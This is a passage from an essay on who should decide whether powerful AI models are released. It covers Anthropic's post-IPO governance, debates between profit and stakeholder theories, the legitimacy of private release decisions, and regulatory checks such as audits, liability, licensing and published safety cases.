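The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it exists to keep the company to its purpose. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three of them by itself, but the fourth needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust's majority therefore depends on one director the founders find acceptable.

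KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also uses an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

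Ordinary investors can't force Anthropic to release a model. The company warned them that it might make decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They can still influence it by selling their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day of trading, so the market's reaction to a release now affects the savings of many of the people who prepare it. This financial motive is weaker for the founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

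Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on its decisions than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal puts these commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue for a full year would be about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in that time. Anthropic could withhold a model for a while, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then received the proceeds of the listing. But in the long run, only growing sales can cover the computing it has agreed to buy.

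On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise is hard to square with the prospectus, in which, on Zvi's reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) also notes that the company gave investors no assurance it would achieve its purpose. Such disclaimers are normal in a prospectus, and omitting them would invite lawsuits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Boston 25 News, expects the company's commitment to be tested when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether companies will relax their safeguards to compete with Chinese open models that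 refuse fewer requests.

### Profit, stakeholders and bystanders

Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that a corporate executive works for the owners and should normally make as much money for them as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. One of his main reasons was that a manager who gives up profits for a social purpose is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the money, which is a job for elected officials. Friedman might therefore have disliked Project Glasswing for much the same reason as Schneier, who objects to a company deciding which infrastructure gets defended first.

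Friedman expected governments to deal with harm to outsiders. If the law does not yet forbid a dangerous release, a manager who follows his view seems free to sell the model, unless ethical custom rules it out. But Friedman also allowed owners to want something other than money. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares after reading its stated purpose have little reason to complain if it pursues that purpose, so even on Friedman's view its managers may withhold a model.

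Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales took this argument further in a 2017 article. Friedman's division of labour assumes that a company can make money and leave its owners to do good with it. This works for donations to an orchestra, but it fails when preventing a harm costs much less than repairing it. Shareholders could not use their dividends to undo a pandemic, for example, and many of them would be harmed by it, either directly or through their shares in banks and hospitals. A manager who considers all of the shareholders' interests, and not just their stake in one company, may therefore have to withhold a model that would raise the share price.

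Stakeholder theories consider everyone with an interest in the company. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) defines stakeholders broadly, including any group that the company's activities affect. Under this definition, a farmer who has never heard of Anthropic is a stakeholder if someone uses its model to make a virus that harms him. Narrower definitions include only groups the company depends on, such as workers, suppliers and customers, so they exclude the farmer.

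Even on the broad definition, directors consider the farmer's interests but the farmer has no vote. The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that managers told to serve several interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of them. Directors could justify releasing a model by citing the patients it would help, or withholding it by citing the people it might endanger, and nobody could show that they had failed in their duty. Friedman relies on the law to protect the farmer, and stakeholder theory relies mostly on the directors' goodwill, so neither helps the farmer much where the law is missing and the directors are mistaken.

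### The right to decide

Even an unbiased company would face the complaint that nobody authorized it to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund makes the same objection to any expert who claims to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* applies this to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview. No regulator could have required the company to withhold the model, and no government could have stopped a general release. People were relieved that the company had chosen well, but they had no protection if the next company chose differently.

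The second of those claims soon proved too strong, since the export-control directive of June showed that the American government had the power to stop a release. But the government had no public criteria for using that power and no procedure for contesting its use. Critics say that both are also missing inside the companies.

Schneier objects that Anthropic has limited staff and expertise, so it will overlook things, and if it overlooks a flaw in the software of a hospital or power grid, people who had no say in the decision will suffer. He also worries about who gets early access. Giving it to the largest software makers is sensible because the model works best on their code, but this leaves out the makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who understands one of those fields could supply the knowledge that the model lacks. Specialists in those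 fields could have warned Anthropic about this if they had taken part in the decision, so excluding them may have made the decision worse as well as less legitimate.

It is hard to find criteria that everyone could accept. A company that decided to help democracies before other states would have to judge which governments qualify, what to do about an ally whose democracy is failing, and how to answer a powerful state that it has refused. A rule of "defenders first" also invites dispute, because people disagree about which defenders are important. An American company will naturally think of the firms that run software Americans use, while a citizen of a smaller country may think first of their national cybersecurity agency. Employees of an AI company have no special authority to settle such disagreements, however good their intentions.

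The objection applies more strongly to some choices than to others. A commenter on Jackson's essay replied that OpenAI created the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. This is a fair point about withholding, because a company normally has no duty to sell a product. But it doesn't justify a risky release, because owning a model doesn't give a company the right to expose strangers to danger. Choosing which partners get access falls in between. A company is usually free to pick its customers, but when access protects people against an attack that rivals' models will soon make possible, its choice also determines who stays exposed.

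### Replies to the objection

Until there is a law, somebody has to decide. Once Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview, releasing it on the ground that the company had no right to restrict it would also have been a decision. The objection to private firms deciding therefore can't settle which option a company should choose, but it does give the company reasons to prefer options that leave the matter open for others, to consult the people affected, and to accept a public body's decision later. It also gives the company a duty not to obstruct laws that would replace its judgement.

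A government may also misuse control over access. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a federal district court in California ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. A higher court may overturn the ruling, but the case supports companies' fear of political punishment. It also shows an advantage of government control, because Anthropic could challenge the designation in court, while a bank left out of Glasswing had no comparable way to challenge Anthropic.

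Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a related argument in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay on his site Hyperdimensional. In a passage quoted by one of his readers, he says governments sometimes keep software flaws secret for espionage or attack, while corporations will use models like Mythos "almost entirely for cyberdefense". An intelligence agency loses the ability to break into foreign computers through a flaw once it tells the software maker, so an agency that controlled access to a model like Mythos could have a reason to leave the public's software unrepaired.

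This is a strong argument against giving the decision to an intelligence or defence agency, but a weaker one against public oversight in general. One of Ball's readers objected that a public body can be independent of the administration in power, and mentioned Britain's AI Security Institute. Another reader thought private companies could not realistically keep control of future AI abilities that threatened the state's monopoly on violence. If that is right, governments will eventually take over these decisions, and it would be better to set the limits on their power beforehand.

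Sam Altman's objection to the government "picking the customers" for GPT-5.6 is about discretion. Officials who approve customers one by one can favour friends and punish critics. A company can do the same, and it may also have commercial reasons to favour large clients. Published rules, such as priority for anyone who maintains software used by more than a certain number of hospitals, would limit the discretion of both.

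No national government has a complete claim to decide either. American voters can remove a president who approves a reckless release, but a Nigerian hospital has no more say over the US government's decision than over Anthropic's. A national law would still be an improvement for the people who live under it. For everyone else, much depends on whether governments share information and give foreign defenders access.

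### Checks from outside

Critics have proposed several checks on companies' decisions, which differ in whether they improve the reasoning or change who has the right to decide.

| Check | Effect on biased reasoning | Effect on legitimacy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Large, if they see the evidence and can publish | Small, if the company can ignore them | Voluntary promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
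| Audits | Moderate, and dependent on who pays | Small | Voluntary under the White House accord |
| Liability | Makes the company bear more of the harm | Gives victims a claim after the harm | General law applies; a lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers is under way |
| Licensing or a power to pause | Replaces the company's judgement with a regulator's | Large, if the law sets the criteria and courts can review decisions | No general licence for releasing models in the United States |
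| Published reasons | Makes poor arguments easier to find | Lets people object, but not decide | Some disclosure required in California, and in New York from January 2027 |

Outside evaluators would find more problems if companies had to argue for safety in a form that others could test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recommends the safety case, which aviation and the energy industry already use. In a safety case, the developer states its claims about a system's safety, gives the evidence, and lists its assumptions and remaining uncertainties. For GPT-6 Astra, one claim might have been that filters stop ordinary users from getting a working attack. An evaluator could then have tried to get one. A safety case can't help with a model that its developer never submits, or with abilities that spread through published research and copying.

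The value of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that emissions were just within the legal limit. In the experiment, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. The assigned auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants polluted less. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Without waiting for a new law, AI developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

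Liability addresses bias directly, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to count it. In the earlier inequality, liability raises *k*. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. These allegations are not proof, and courts usually find it easier to award damages for an injury that has happened than for a risk.

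Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can lose at most its whole value. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims. If a release had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $15 billion. It would have a financial reason to ignore the other $85 billion. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap for harms of moderate size, but no insurer could cover a pandemic.

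A licence would give a regulator part of the decision. Just Security proposes licensing training runs above a certain amount of computing and letting regulators test a model before broad release and pause deployment if the model crosses limits set in advance. It compares the power to pause to bank stress tests. The regulator would use this power only when a company wanted to release a model broadly, so it would not affect models kept for internal use. The training licence could cover those, but the regulator would have to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do.

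Existing laws stop well short of this. According to Just Security in April 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information about frontier models but do not let regulators halt a release. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general sue when a model caused or materially enabled catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, with enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026. But it does not specify how far providers must reduce those risks, which leaves much of the judgement to the company. President Trump's June order disclaims compulsory licensing, though the administration's unpublished testing framework may work like a licence in practice.

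Badly drafted exemptions could make a licensing law counterproductive. One of Ball's readers considers a scheme that exempts any model no more capable than the best open-weight model. A company that cared only about profit could then exempt its new model by publishing the weights. It could sell the hosted version at once, and would lose little by publishing if few others had the chips to run the model well. The law would reward the company for choosing the least reversible form of release. A legislator could close this loophole by comparing new models only with open-weight models that other companies had released before a fixed date.

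Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but asked how outsiders could evaluate models without companies "just capturing regulation for their benefit". The danger is greatest where only the developers have the staff and computing power to run the tests, because a regulator that depends on them could adopt their bias even though it has the right to decide.

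Publishing reasons is the easiest of these checks, and a company can do it without waiting for a legislature. Schneier asks for mandatory disclosure of a model's overall performance, independent audits, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic could have published Mythos Preview's false alarm rate in April without revealing any unrepaired flaws. Readers could then have judged how much skilled human work an attacker would still need, which was one of the main uncertainties about how dangerous the model was.
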